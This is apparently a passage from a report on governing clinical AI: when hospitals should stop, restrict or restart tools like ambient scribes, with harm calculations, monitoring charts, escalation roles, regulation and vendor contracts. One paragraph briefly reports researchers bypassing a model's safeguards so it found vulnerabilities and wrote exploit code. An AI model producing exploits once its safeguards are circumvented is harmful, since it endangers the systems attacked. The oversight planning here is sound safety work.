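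Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended*.

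A security finding unrelated to medicine triggered the order. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic argued that weaker models could do the same and called the order a misunderstanding. A hospital would have had no warning of the shutdown, even if it had monitored its own notes perfectly.

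Anthropic names no clinical users of Fable 5, and few hospitals could have come to rely on a model within three days. The case shows how an upstream stop works but offers no evidence that it affected patients. If the same order had applied to a model that a scribe vendor had used for a year, every clinic using the scribe could have lost its drafts that Friday evening, unless the vendor had already tested another model.

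Access returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to wait longer. The restored service has a new filter that blocks more requests, including some harmless ones about coding. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A hospital that had validated Fable 5 before the suspension would need to rerun its tests, because some of its requests might now go to a model it had not checked for that task.

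### What recurs

In the published accounts, people noticed the problems before any automated monitor did. Nurses complained in Michigan, a member of the public sent screenshots of Tessa, and researchers at another company reported the weakness in Fable 5. In *The AI investment strategy for health systems*, from Becker's Hospital Review, a technology chief at the Chicago health system Rush says hospitals need front-line staff to speak up when AI goes wrong. But people had reported problems with Tessa months earlier, and those reports led only to small repairs.

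Stopping the system was quick once someone with authority accepted that there was a problem. NEDA took less than a day, and Anthropic suspended its models on the day of the order. A faster shutdown mechanism would have made little difference in either case. NEDA would have gained more by testing the whole chatbot in response to the October complaint.

When operators could not isolate the faulty part, they also shut down more than the problem required. Anthropic could not distinguish foreign users from Americans, so it cut off both. Michigan could silence its alerts without losing the scores, which made its stop the easiest to reverse. None of these accounts measures what happened to patients while the system was off.

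### The stops that nobody hears about

These cases are unrepresentative because of how they became public. The chair of Michigan's AI committee publishes research on such tools. Maxwell posted about Tessa on social media just after NPR had reported that the helpline was closing. Anthropic had to explain itself to customers around the world, and UW Health's staff wrote about a governance system they considered successful. A hospital that turns off an ambient scribe for two days to fix a setting has little reason to tell anyone. Washington University did briefly state that it had paused and reworked some Epic tools, but such reports are rare, and this one gave no dates or results.

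Failures can stay hidden in the same way. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* describes software that failed for months to flag drugs missing from a Chattanooga hospital. A state nursing board's order against the nurse brought the failure to light. One outside expert suspected that staff had used the software wrongly. US hospitals do not have to report malfunctions in such software. According to Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, health care also lacks a central system for tracking wrong AI outputs. In August 2026 ECRI widened its own reporting network to collect reports of them.

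The published record probably overstates how often stops are public, late and disruptive, because short stops with a working fallback attract no attention. It may also miss the worst cases, in which a hospital lost a tool, harmed a patient and settled the matter privately. Without a count of all stops, nobody can calculate what share went well.

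## When is it safer to stop than to carry on?

On Wednesday morning, the hospital in the running example knows of two faulty notes and can only guess how many others exist. It can leave the scribe on, restrict it or switch it off, and patients face some risk whichever it chooses.

### The case for stopping first

The hospital knows very little about the extent of the fault. Two lost negations in about 200 checked notes fit a true rate of 0.12% to 3.6% (the 95% confidence interval), or between 10 and 285 faulty notes a day. The update may also have damaged something nobody has checked, such as doses, and Kellogg and colleagues warn that several tools can share one weakness. Switching off the scribe prevents new errors whatever the true rate is. But further checks would soon reduce the uncertainty. If reviewers checked 600 more of the existing notes and found three faulty ones, the range would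 narrow to roughly 0.2–1.5%. Not knowing the extent of the fault is therefore a better reason to stop for a day or two than for a month.

The errors are also persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Text can mislead doctors too. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not deal with the errors adequately, and Medical Economics reports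 that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Both experiments were simulations with far more errors than the running example. They give good reason to distrust ordinary review, but they don't rule out a stricter check that takes the clinician straight to the doubtful sentence.

Stopping a model is easier to undo than many clinical decisions. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, written for intensive care, treats the reversibility of a decision as one measure of how much oversight a model needs. Reversibility is a good reason to stop a scribe, which a hospital can switch back on in minutes. It is a weaker reason to stop a triage tool, because restarting the tool can't undo the delay for a patient with chest pain who spent an hour waiting while it was off.

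### The case for cutting back first

Shutting the scribe down completely means losing its accurate notes along with the faulty ones. That loss is real but smaller than it seems, because clinicians can't tell which notes are faulty without checking them all.

Stopping the model can also overload staff, and tired people make mistakes. A degraded mode can overload them too unless its checks are narrow, because comparing every draft with its full transcript would take clinicians more time than working without the scribe.

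The best argument for a milder control is that people will use it sooner. If the only option is a full stop that sends 400 clinicians back to typing, someone who finds one faulty note on Monday will probably wait for more proof. If staff would impose checks on Tuesday but would not accept a full stop until Thursday, the milder control would protect patients for two extra days. However, staff could also use it as an excuse to avoid a full stop, unless the hospital enforces the milder control's time limit.

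### Comparing the harms

A calculation can show which option does the least harm. N is the number of visits a day and p is the share of notes with the fault. Normal review misses a share u of those faults, and stricter review misses a smaller share u′. Each missed fault has a chance h of harming the patient. The added harm per visit is c with no scribe and c′ with a reduced one.

| Option | Expected harms a day | At a fault rate of 0.5% |
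|---|---|---|
| Carry on | N × p × u × h | 0.20 |
| Degraded mode | N × (p × u′ × h + c′) | 0.096 |
| Stop | N × c | 0.08 |

The last column uses invented values: N = 8,000, u = 0.5, u′ = 0.2, h = 0.01, c = 0.00001 and c′ = 0.000002. If the scribe stays on, 20 of the 40 faulty notes get past review each day. One in 100 of those harms a patient, which is one patient every five days.

Carrying on and the degraded mode do equal harm when p = c′ ÷ (h × (u − u′)), which is 0.067% with these values. The degraded mode and stopping do equal harm when p = (c − c′) ÷ (h × u′), which is 0.4% at the same values. Carrying on therefore does the least harm below about five faulty notes a day, the degraded mode between about five and 32, and stopping above 32.

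At the running example's 40 a day, stopping is slightly safer than the degraded mode, preventing about one more harm every two months. Either option prevents one harm every eight to ten days compared with carrying on. Choosing wrongly between checks and a stop would therefore do little harm compared with leaving the scribe on while the hospital debated the choice. More sampling would not settle that choice quickly, since reviewers would need more than 30,000 notes to reliably distinguish a rate of 0.5% from 0.4%.

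### How much the answer depends on the guesses

No study of scribes has measured c. If it is ten times higher than first assumed, at one harm per 10,000 visits, the degraded mode is best up to a fault rate of 4.9%. Stopping the scribe in the running example would then cause 0.8 harms a day, four times as many as leaving the fault in place. If c′ is also ten times higher, because a reduced service strains staff too, carrying on is best up to a fault rate of 0.67%, and the hospital should keep the scribe running as it is. If c is instead ten times lower than first assumed and c′ is unchanged, stopping is best above 0.02%.

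The quality of the stricter check matters almost as much. At a fault rate of 0.5%, the check has to catch at least 84% of faults for the degraded mode to beat stopping. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so about 12% of them remained. If the scribe's check worked as well, the degraded mode would cause 0.065 harms a day and beat stopping. If the check caught no more than ordinary review does, the degraded mode would be worse than carrying on, because it would add work without removing any more errors.

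Another weakness of the calculation is that p includes every fault, when it should include only those beyond what the replacement would make, since clinicians' own notes contain errors too. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a University of California, Davis, pilot in which physicians judged that 19 of 356 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. With p at the full 5.3% and the other original values unchanged, the formula gives 2.1 harms a day, which would imply that every hospital should switch off its scribe permanently. The invented h may also be too high, since the physicians rated possible harm and did not follow the patients.

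### Deciding before the fault rate is known

A hospital that waits for a reliable estimate of p keeps the model running by default. It can instead decide beforehand how much evidence will trigger each response, and track that evidence with a sequential test, which updates after every reviewed note.

Suppose a healthy scribe loses a negation in 0.05% of notes and a faulty one in 0.5%. The faulty scribe is ten times as likely to produce a bad note, so each bad note multiplies the evidence ratio by 10. Each sound note multiplies it by 0.995 ÷ 0.9995, or 0.9955. In the table, the ratio starts at 1 on Monday and reviewers find one bad note each day.

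| Notes checked | Bad notes found | Evidence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 100, by Monday evening | 1 | 6.4 |
| 200, by Tuesday evening | 2 | 41 |

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) summarises a method by Sadhuka and colleagues that raises an alarm when a ratio of this kind reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. For a 5% chance, the limit is 20. Reviewers can check the ratio after every note without increasing that chance, whereas repeating an ordinary significance test after each note would produce more false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues designed the method to follow a single run of a model step by step, so applying it to a series of notes goes beyond its original use.

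Here the alarm would have come by Tuesday evening, so the hospital could have stopped the scribe before Wednesday's first visit instead of at 10:00, preventing about eight more faulty notes. But the reviewers were lucky, because 200 notes from this scribe would contain two or more faulty ones only about 26% of the time.

The 5% guarantee needs a definite starting point, such as the night of a known update. If the test ran for months, thousands of sound notes would push the ratio close to zero, and a new fault would take a long time to raise it again. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the ratio fall below 1. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the formula in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition and the floor of 1 into 0. However, a CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes.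 With a limit of 20 and 100 notes a day, it would detect the running fault after about 440 notes on average, or four and a half days. Without a fault, it would give a false alarm about once every 14,000 notes, or 140 clinic days.

Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tried such charts on a similarly rare event, a low score for a newborn's condition five minutes after birth. Among women having their first baby at a Bristol hospital, the normal rate was 0.60%, and the chart was set to detect a 50% rise in the odds. With a low alarm limit, it would detect the rise after 710 births on average and give a false alarm after 1,730. With a higher limit, these averages rose to 1,300 and 4,420. When they replayed the records for 2005, the chart gave alarms at the 755th and 1,387th of these births. The hospital already recorded a score for each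 baby, whereas someone has to check each AI note against its recording.

### What a false alarm costs

A hospital could also act on the first bad note. It would then respond to the running fault after 200 notes on average, more than two days sooner than with the CUSUM, but a healthy scribe would cause about 12 false alarms a year. If every alarm stopped the scribe for a day, each false alarm would add 0.06 harms under the original values. The extra false alarms would add about 0.64 harms a year, while faster detection would prevent 0.29 harms for each real fault, so the rule would be worthwhile only if real faults occurred more than about twice a year.

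The balance changes if the first bad note triggers narrow checks instead of a stop, because a day of unnecessary checks adds only 0.004 harms. A sensible rule would therefore be to start checks at the first confirmed fault and stop the scribe when the ratio reaches 20.

These figures leave out the damage to staff's trust. Clinicians who see a dozen false alarms a year may stop taking them seriously, and a hospital that runs ten such CUSUM charts could have a false alarm every 14 clinic days. The hospital may still need several charts, because *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the useful signal may be one subgroup's error rate, which an overall average could hide.

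An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. Sibanda and Sibanda would check the accuracy of the data first. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends that the hospital then investigate the root cause before choosing a correction. For a scribe, a reviewer can replay the recording to confirm that the patient said "no", which takes minutes and need not delay the response.

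### Events that justify an immediate stop

One event can be enough to justify stopping if it almost never happens in a healthy system. Suppose a working scribe puts one patient's history into another's note once in ten million notes, while one that has begun to mix up recordings does so once in 10,000. A single such note multiplies the odds of this fault by 1,000. If the hospital had put the chance of the fault at only one in 500, it would now be about two in three.

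Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital paperwork and messaging, propose stop rules for such events:

- If an uncorrected statement about the wrong patient reaches a signed discharge summary, the hospital could suspend that workflow and investigate.
- If identifiable data leave the approved environment, it could suspend access immediately.
- If a message reaches a patient without the required human approval, it could return to releasing messages by hand.

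Under these rules, no average benefit can excuse a breach, whereas in the harm comparison a large enough c always outweighs the fault. The two approaches will usually lead to the same decision for a scribe. But when no nurses are available, an absolute rule for a triage tool could do more harm than the fault itself. Wang and Wang don't apply their rules to diagnosis or treatment support, and they describe the scheme as unvalidated. A hospital that wants an absolute rule for triage must keep enough staff ready to obey it safely.

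### What the governance literature proposes

Most governance papers recommend triggers but give no numbers. Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, wants hospitals to set criteria beforehand for restricting, pausing or withdrawing a tool, based on signs such as missed cases and a growing burden of false positives. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, similar to the two-step trigger for the scribe. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* calls for rollback or human takeover when invented content exceeds a set level. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, on AI in reproductive health, gives the unavailability of required inputs as a reason to suspend a system, a trigger that needs no statistics.

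*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) suggests a formal review when people override more than 15% of the verdicts of a model that grades other models. That threshold would work badly for a scribe. Physicians in the Davis pilot edited 85% of the 960 notes with data, so counting every edit as an override would trigger reviews constantly. If only edits that restored a missing negation counted, the running fault would never trigger a review, because it affects 0.5% of notes.

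El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, examined 25 reviews and found that thresholds for action were poorly standardised. They cite a review by Andersen and colleagues in which only nine of 39 sources on monitoring clinical AI described methods tested or implemented in clinical practice. The evidence ratio of 20 is likewise a choice about how many false alarms are acceptable, not an established clinical standard.

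### Why a risk tier is not enough

Many frameworks sort AI tools into risk tiers, with stricter oversight for more dangerous uses. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* uses four criteria: how severe the harm could be, whether it is reversible, how readily users can act on the output, and how many people the tool reaches. These criteria help estimate the harm from a tool's errors, but not the harm from losing the tool. For example, a triage tool belongs in a high tier because its mistakes are dangerous, but losing it without warning is also dangerous.

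Suppose reviewers miss half of a triage tool's faults, and 5% of the missed faults harm someone. If no nurse is ready to take over and the risk of harm per case from stopping the tool (c) is 0.001, stopping is safer than carrying on only when the fault rate is above 4%. If nurses can take over within minutes and c falls to 0.00005, stopping is safer above 0.2%. Preparing a fallback therefore makes stopping the safer choice at a twentieth of the fault rate.

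### Switching it back on

Before the scribe in the running example returns to use, the vendor should be able to identify what in Sunday night's update made the model drop negations. If it can't, returning to the earlier version is safer than accepting a newer one that only appears to work. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly treats retraining as an option after the cause has been investigated, not as an automatic response.

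The hospital then tests the repair on the visits that failed. The look-back would have found about 66 faulty notes with recordings, and the repaired scribe should draft each one several times because its output varies. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, which tested its method on a text-messaging programme for people giving up tobacco, recommends setting the pass mark beforehand and repeating the test after each revision. But a vendor can correct the 66 known cases and leave others broken. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) makes the related point that AI graders need both a fixed set of test cases and clinicians' review of new ones.

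Silent running, in which a model's drafts stay hidden, tests the model on new cases from live visits, and can test a backup model in the same way. El Arab and colleagues cite a review of 75 silent evaluations of clinical AI, which found that performance often fell when models moved from old records to live data. Passing a test on saved recordings is therefore not enough.

The harm comparison suggests how long silent running should last. If reviewers find no lost negations in 750 notes, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.4%, which is low enough to restart with compulsory checks. The review takes about 62 hours at five minutes a note. A healthy scribe would fail this test about 31% of the time, so one bad note should lead to a larger sample rather than an automatic refusal to restart. The checks are no longer worthwhile once the rate is below 0.067%, but showing that would take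 about 4,500 clean notes and 375 hours. Even a healthy scribe would usually fail that test, because it would lose about two negations in 4,500 notes, so the hospital may have to settle for evidence that the scribe is no worse than before the update.

It can gather that evidence through a staged release, starting with a small group as in the earlier canary example and keeping the checks compulsory. If the CUSUM raises no alarm and reviewers find errors at the old rate, the release can extend to more clinics. The previous version and the manual procedure should stay ready throughout.

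Finally, a named person approves the return in writing. Wang and Wang propose that the record list the evidence reviewed, the remaining uncertainties, the exact uses approved, who can stop the tool again and when the decision is due for review. The approval should cover only one version of the scribe, so that it doesn't carry over to the next update.

### First responses by failure and use

The table lists suggested first steps for when the investigation is still unfinished. They apply only if a fallback is ready, and they are based on design reasoning and have not been tested as protocols.

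| Failure | Scribes, summaries and message drafts | Triage and background screens | Agents | Patient chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer, or answers too slow to use | Staff do the task themselves after a set wait | Staff take over the queue at once | Close the task queue and reconcile unfinished jobs | Show the emergency message and bring in nurses |
| False or missing content, extent unknown | Start checks at the first confirmed fault; stop at the preset limit | Staff review every case while the tool runs out of sight | Remove permission to act; people handle the proposals | Stop, and transfer patients to nurses |
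| False or missing content with a known pattern | Withdraw the affected uses and check the rest | Staff review the affected group | Block the affected actions | Send the affected topics to nurses |
| Changed behaviour after an update, no fault confirmed | Roll back if possible; otherwise review more notes | Roll back if possible; staff double-check a sample | A person approves every action | Roll back, or stop if that is impossible |
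| Missing or corrupted input | Pause the tool for the affected patients | Staff take over until the data feed works | Freeze actions that depend on the data | Disconnect the record; nurses answer personal questions |
| Security breach | Revoke access and keep the logs | Revoke access; staff take over at once | Revoke credentials, even in mid-task | Revoke access; show the emergency message from outside the model |
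| One severe event, such as a mix-up of patients | Stop that workflow | Move staff in, then stop within minutes | Stop new jobs; finish or reverse those under way | Stop, and call the patients affected |

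## Who may stop the system, and who must?

A preset trigger protects patients only if someone on duty has the authority to act on it. Suppose that, in the running example, reviewers found no faulty notes on Monday. At 2:00 on Tuesday morning, a man comes to the emergency department with a sprained ankle. A nurse opens his clinic note from Monday, which lists chest pain, and he tells her he has never had any. She is the first to find the lost negation, but she doesn't use the scribe and has no button to stop it.

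The response depends on whom she tells. If she files a safety report, it may wait until the patient-safety office opens. The IT help desk may treat her call as a complaint about a colleague's note, because the scribe is running normally. The IT analyst on call can switch the scribe off but can't judge whether the note is wrong. The senior doctor on call, who can judge the note, may not know that the scribe can be switched off.

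One phone number could connect these people. An on-call lead asks the doctor to open the transcript, which shows that the patient said "no chest pain". The analyst confirms that the scribe drafted the note. It is now 2:30, and the clinics open at 8:00. Under the two-step rule suggested earlier, one confirmed fault triggers compulsory checks. Between Tuesday's first visit and the stop at 10:00 on Wednesday, the scribe writes 48 faulty notes. With the invented values used earlier, ordinary review would miss 24 of them, and the stricter checks would miss about 10.

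The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to give clinicians an easy way to report faulty AI output, separate from IT support tickets, and to have a qualified person review the reports, but its governance guide sets no time limit for the review. The guide's chart of responsibilities makes security and IT operations staff responsible for switching the tool off. The chief information security officer is accountable for security and the chief medical officer for clinical safety. The chart also lists people to consult, including the privacy officer and the patient safety officer, but at night it makes more sense to stop the tool first and consult them afterwards. Bedside staff don't appear in that part of the chart, so a hospital that copies it still has to give nurses a way to reach the person who can switch the tool off.

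### Three ways to assign the decision

A hospital could let anyone stop a tool, leave the decision to an on-call lead, or reserve it for a committee. The harm comparison can help roughly weigh the harm from delayed stops against the harm from needless ones. With its invented values, leaving the faulty scribe on causes 0.12 more harms a day than stopping it, and needlessly stopping a healthy scribe for a day causes 0.06. The delays in the table are also assumptions.

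| Who decides | Delay before the stop | Added harm per real fault | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | None | None | Many |
| On-call lead | Half an hour of clinic time | 0.006 | Few |
| Committee | Two clinic days | 0.24 | Fewest |

If the on-call lead prevents one needless day-long stop, that makes up for ten half-hour delays. The committee's two-day delay does as much harm as four needless stops, so waiting for the committee makes sense only if it would prevent more than four for each real fault.

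The hospital can reasonably let anyone stop the scribe, provided that someone reviews each stop quickly. If each of the 400 clinicians stopped it needlessly once in ten years, there would be 40 needless stops a year. These would cause 2.4 harms if each lasted a day, but only 0.12 if the on-call lead restored the service within half an hour. The calculation leaves out the irritation of 40 interruptions, which could make staff reluctant to use the switch when they should. It also doesn't apply to a triage tool, because half an hour without it can be too long.

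An on-call lead can be asleep, in surgery or out of signal, so someone on site needs the power to act if the lead doesn't answer. A committee is harder to reach because it needs several people at once. In the council's model charter, a quorum must include clinical, security and privacy representatives. Under the charter, the committee meets monthly and holds extra meetings for incidents, although the council's policy template specifies only quarterly meetings. In the council's chart, the committee is merely informed when someone uses the switch.

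The best arrangement probably combines all three. The table proposes what each level could do without asking anyone else.

| Level | May do alone | Must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse or doctor | Stop using the tool for their own patients; halt an agent's next action on one of them | Call the on-call lead |
| Person in charge of a unit | Switch the tool off in that unit if the fallback is ready; stop it everywhere if the lead doesn't answer within 15 minutes | Tell staff and start the downtime procedure |
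| On-call clinical lead, with IT | Restrict or stop any tool across the hospital | Move staff in for triage and patient chat; record the reason |
| On-call security staff | Revoke a hijacked agent's credentials | Tell the clinical lead which tasks have stopped |
| Committee | Set triggers beforehand; approve a return after a confirmed fault; retire a tool | Review every stop, including the needless ones |

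This is design reasoning, and a hospital would have to adapt it to its night staff. The council suggests that hospitals with fewer than 200 beds give AI governance to an existing committee and a part-time coordinator. There, the senior nurse on site may have to act as the on-call lead. Staff also need to know that nobody will punish them for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary, or they will wait for proof they can't get at night.

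### What European law will require

The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider (usually the vendor) and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). Three of its articles deal with stopping a system it classes as high-risk.

- **Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Where appropriate, the person overseeing it must be able to override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.
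- **Article 26** requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a hospital has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may pose an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also inform the vendor and the national authority without undue delay.
- **Article 20** applies when a provider has reason to consider that its system breaches the Act. It must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform the hospitals that use it. If the system poses a risk, it must also investigate the cause.

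A hospital can be required to act before it knows the exact fault rate. Article 26 does not mention a reduced mode, but a hospital could argue that switching off one dangerous function suspends the part that creates the risk. Keeping the whole tool on with extra checks is harder to reconcile with the wording, even where it is expected to do less harm.

The article also makes no exception for a hospital without a fallback. If a triage tool became dangerous on a night when no nurse was free, the hospital would have to suspend it and find someone to read the messages. Article 14 covers how the system stops, but the hospital has to arrange care for the patients who were relying on it.

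None of these three duties applies yet. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues wrote their guidance for hospitals, *The EU AI Act* (2026), when the duties were due to start in August 2026. They cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July has since postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, which include the triage of emergency patients, and the later one to AI covered by product-safety law, such as many medical devices. From those dates, deployers and providers that break the rules for high-risk systems can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

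Many of the language-model tools in hospitals may fall outside the high-risk class. Dennstädt and colleagues expect that class to cover diagnostic tools, decision support and patient triage, and they treat appointment scheduling, document indexing and translation as lower-risk uses. They also put symptom checkers on hospital websites in a lower class. That assumption is risky for a checker that tells patients how urgently they need care, because such a tool may count as a medical device. An ambient scribe that only drafts notes could also fall outside the high-risk class, but one that queues orders might not, because classification depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose for the product.

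The Act would not require a stop button or a suspension for a scribe outside the high-risk class, so the hospital would have to secure both through its contract and its own rules. A hospital that builds a high-risk system and uses it under its own name takes on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

### The United States and England

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 26 for clinical AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but Congress has excluded much administrative software and some decision support whose basis a clinician can review independently. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) lists ambient listening tools as not regulated by the FDA. New functions can change that status, so a hospital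 should check it again when its scribe starts to suggest orders or diagnoses.

Manufacturers carry out most device recalls voluntarily. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death, it can order the manufacturer to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it. It can then order a recall, which for software may mean repairing the product instead of removing it. These powers don't cover an AI scribe that isn't a device, even if it records many false symptoms.

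The FDA also lets manufacturers get some future changes to an AI device approved in advance, through a predetermined change control plan, and then make them without a new review each time. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to ask whether a device has such a plan and what it covers. A hospital that wants to test each update before using it needs a contract that entitles it to notice, because the FDA's approval of the plan doesn't guarantee notice.

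Federal health-IT rules have required transparency about the decision-support tools in certified record systems, but the health department has proposed removing some of these requirements. Hospitals could then have to negotiate for information that vendors must now provide, such as how they developed and tested a model. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on responsible AI with the Coalition for Health AI in 2025. The council expects AI-specific accreditation requirements to follow and advises hospitals to design their governance accordingly.

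England has two clinical-safety standards for health IT, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their products. Both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and a log of hazards and the measures that control them. NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes applies these standards to scribes and treats products that use generative AI to summarise a visit as likely medical devices. The same scribe could therefore be regulated as a medical device in England but not in the United States. The hazard log is a good place to record the dangers of both a false note and losing the scribe. But the clinical safety officer may not be on duty at night, so an English hospital still needs an on-call arrangement.

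### A template that only stops

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide has the most detailed incident template of the council's 2026 publications on clinical AI. The announcement, *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026), says the guide mainly covers cybersecurity and tells hospitals to maintain a broader programme for other AI risks. That focus affects how well the template handles a fault like the lost negation.

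The template, Appendix L of the guide, covers six types of incident: model failure, deliberate manipulation, poisoned data, a privacy breach, an unauthorised action by an agent, and a compromised supplier. For each type, the Health Sector Coordinating Council asks the hospital to write down the warning signs, the immediate containment steps, a way to identify affected patients and decisions, the evidence to preserve, and the conditions for recovery. For containment, it suggests a kill switch, revoked credentials and isolation.

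Appendix L therefore does not distinguish stopping a system from degrading it. The council mentions rollback and increased human oversight elsewhere in the guide, but a team working from the template at night would not see those options. On Tuesday morning, with a single confirmed fault, the team would have had to either switch off every scribe or leave them all running. A hospital can fix this by adding a line under each incident type stating the permitted reduced mode, the checks it requires and when it expires.

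The template also makes the security chief the incident commander. This suits an attack, but the lost negation involves no attacker, and the main question is how many patients a false symptom could harm. The on-call clinical lead should be in command unless there are signs of intrusion.

A third gap is that the trigger for model failure is a fall in accuracy of "X%", and each hospital must fill in the number. The council's example is a sepsis model whose sensitivity drops from 0.85 to 0.60. An overall accuracy score would hide specific errors such as lost negations, so a scribe needs triggers for those errors. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025) announced separate playbooks for AI-related cyber incidents, but these may not cover ordinary faults either.

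### Knowing what else will stop

The person who can shut off a model also needs to know which tools depend on it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council asks hospitals to record the underlying model for each application and to estimate the clinical effect of losing it. It also wants boards to be told, at least quarterly, how many clinical systems depend on the same model or vendor. Its sample report describes seven clinical systems that rely on one model provider. If the on-call lead blocks that provider at the gateway to stop a scribe, the other six tools may stop as well.

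The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants vendors of higher-risk systems to supply an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, software, hosting services and subcontractors behind a product. According to the council's *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026), many hospitals have incomplete or outdated lists of their vendors. An automatic update can also add AI to an existing product without a purchase review. Such a tool may have no named owner, so nobody would know whom to call about it at night.

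A list for the board can be too general for an emergency. The on-call lead needs a one-page version that gives each tool's switch, the other tools that switch affects, the fallback and the vendor's emergency number.

### Contract terms that make a stop usable

A hospital may have the right to stop a tool but find that only the vendor can turn it off, or that the logs are gone. The table lists suggestions from the council's two guides and shows how they apply in the running example.

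| Term | What the council suggests | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-held switch | Ask every vendor whether the hospital can safely disable or bypass the tool | Stop the scribe without having to reach the vendor |
| Notice of updates | For example, 30 days, or 72 hours for security patches, with a right to delay or reject | Test the new version before Monday's clinics |
| Rollback | An agreed procedure, with help from the vendor | Return to Friday's version |
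| Logs | Access for the customer | Date the change and find the affected notes |
| Incident notice | For example, 24–48 hours in one guide; no later than 72 hours in the other | Stop before the fault runs for a week |
| Notice of retirement | At least 12–18 months | Test a replacement and train staff |

The switch is the easiest of these to overlook. The Health Sector Coordinating Council lists it in its questions for every vendor whose product handles patient data, but not in the sample clauses it tells hospitals to prioritise. A vendor's "yes" on a questionnaire may not bind it later, so the contract should state who controls the switch, what it stops and whether it works when the vendor's support desk is closed.

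The deadlines for incident notice mainly cover security breaches, manipulated models and failures of integrity, and a vendor could argue that a dropped "no" is none of these. The contract should count any fault that puts false clinical content into the record as an incident. Even then, 72 hours is a long time for a busy tool. If the vendor discovered the fault on Monday morning and took the full three days to report it, the scribe would write 120 faulty notes before the hospital heard about it.

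Another sample clause requires notice "within 30 days of material changes" to the supply chain, such as a new model provider. A vendor could read this as permission to tell the hospital a month afterwards. In that month, which has about 21 clinic days, the fault in the running example would affect 840 notes. A hospital should ask for notice before any change of model, as the council suggests for updates that change how the model behaves.

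Vendors have reasons to resist some of these terms. A vendor that serves hundreds of hospitals from a shared service can't keep an old version running indefinitely for each of them, and a hospital that rejects a security patch may expose others. A compromise would be to keep the old version available for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. For small hospitals, which have less bargaining power, the council includes the ability to defer or reverse material changes among the minimum terms to seek, ahead of more detailed reporting.

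### When the vendor or model provider acts first

No contract lets a hospital keep a model running after its provider decides to stop it. A provider may suspend the model because of an attack or a government order, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and the scribe's vendor may learn of it only when the hospital does. Notice periods for planned retirements don't help then. In Europe, Article 20 will require some providers to act immediately, and it does not make them wait for hospitals to arrange a fallback.

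The contract between the hospital and the scribe's vendor doesn't bind the company that supplies the model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that vendors pass security and privacy requirements on to their subcontractors and tell customers when those relationships change. A hospital can ask its vendor to do the same with requirements for retirement notices and old versions. If the model supplier gives only 60 days' notice, a vendor that has promised the hospital 12 months must have another model ready.

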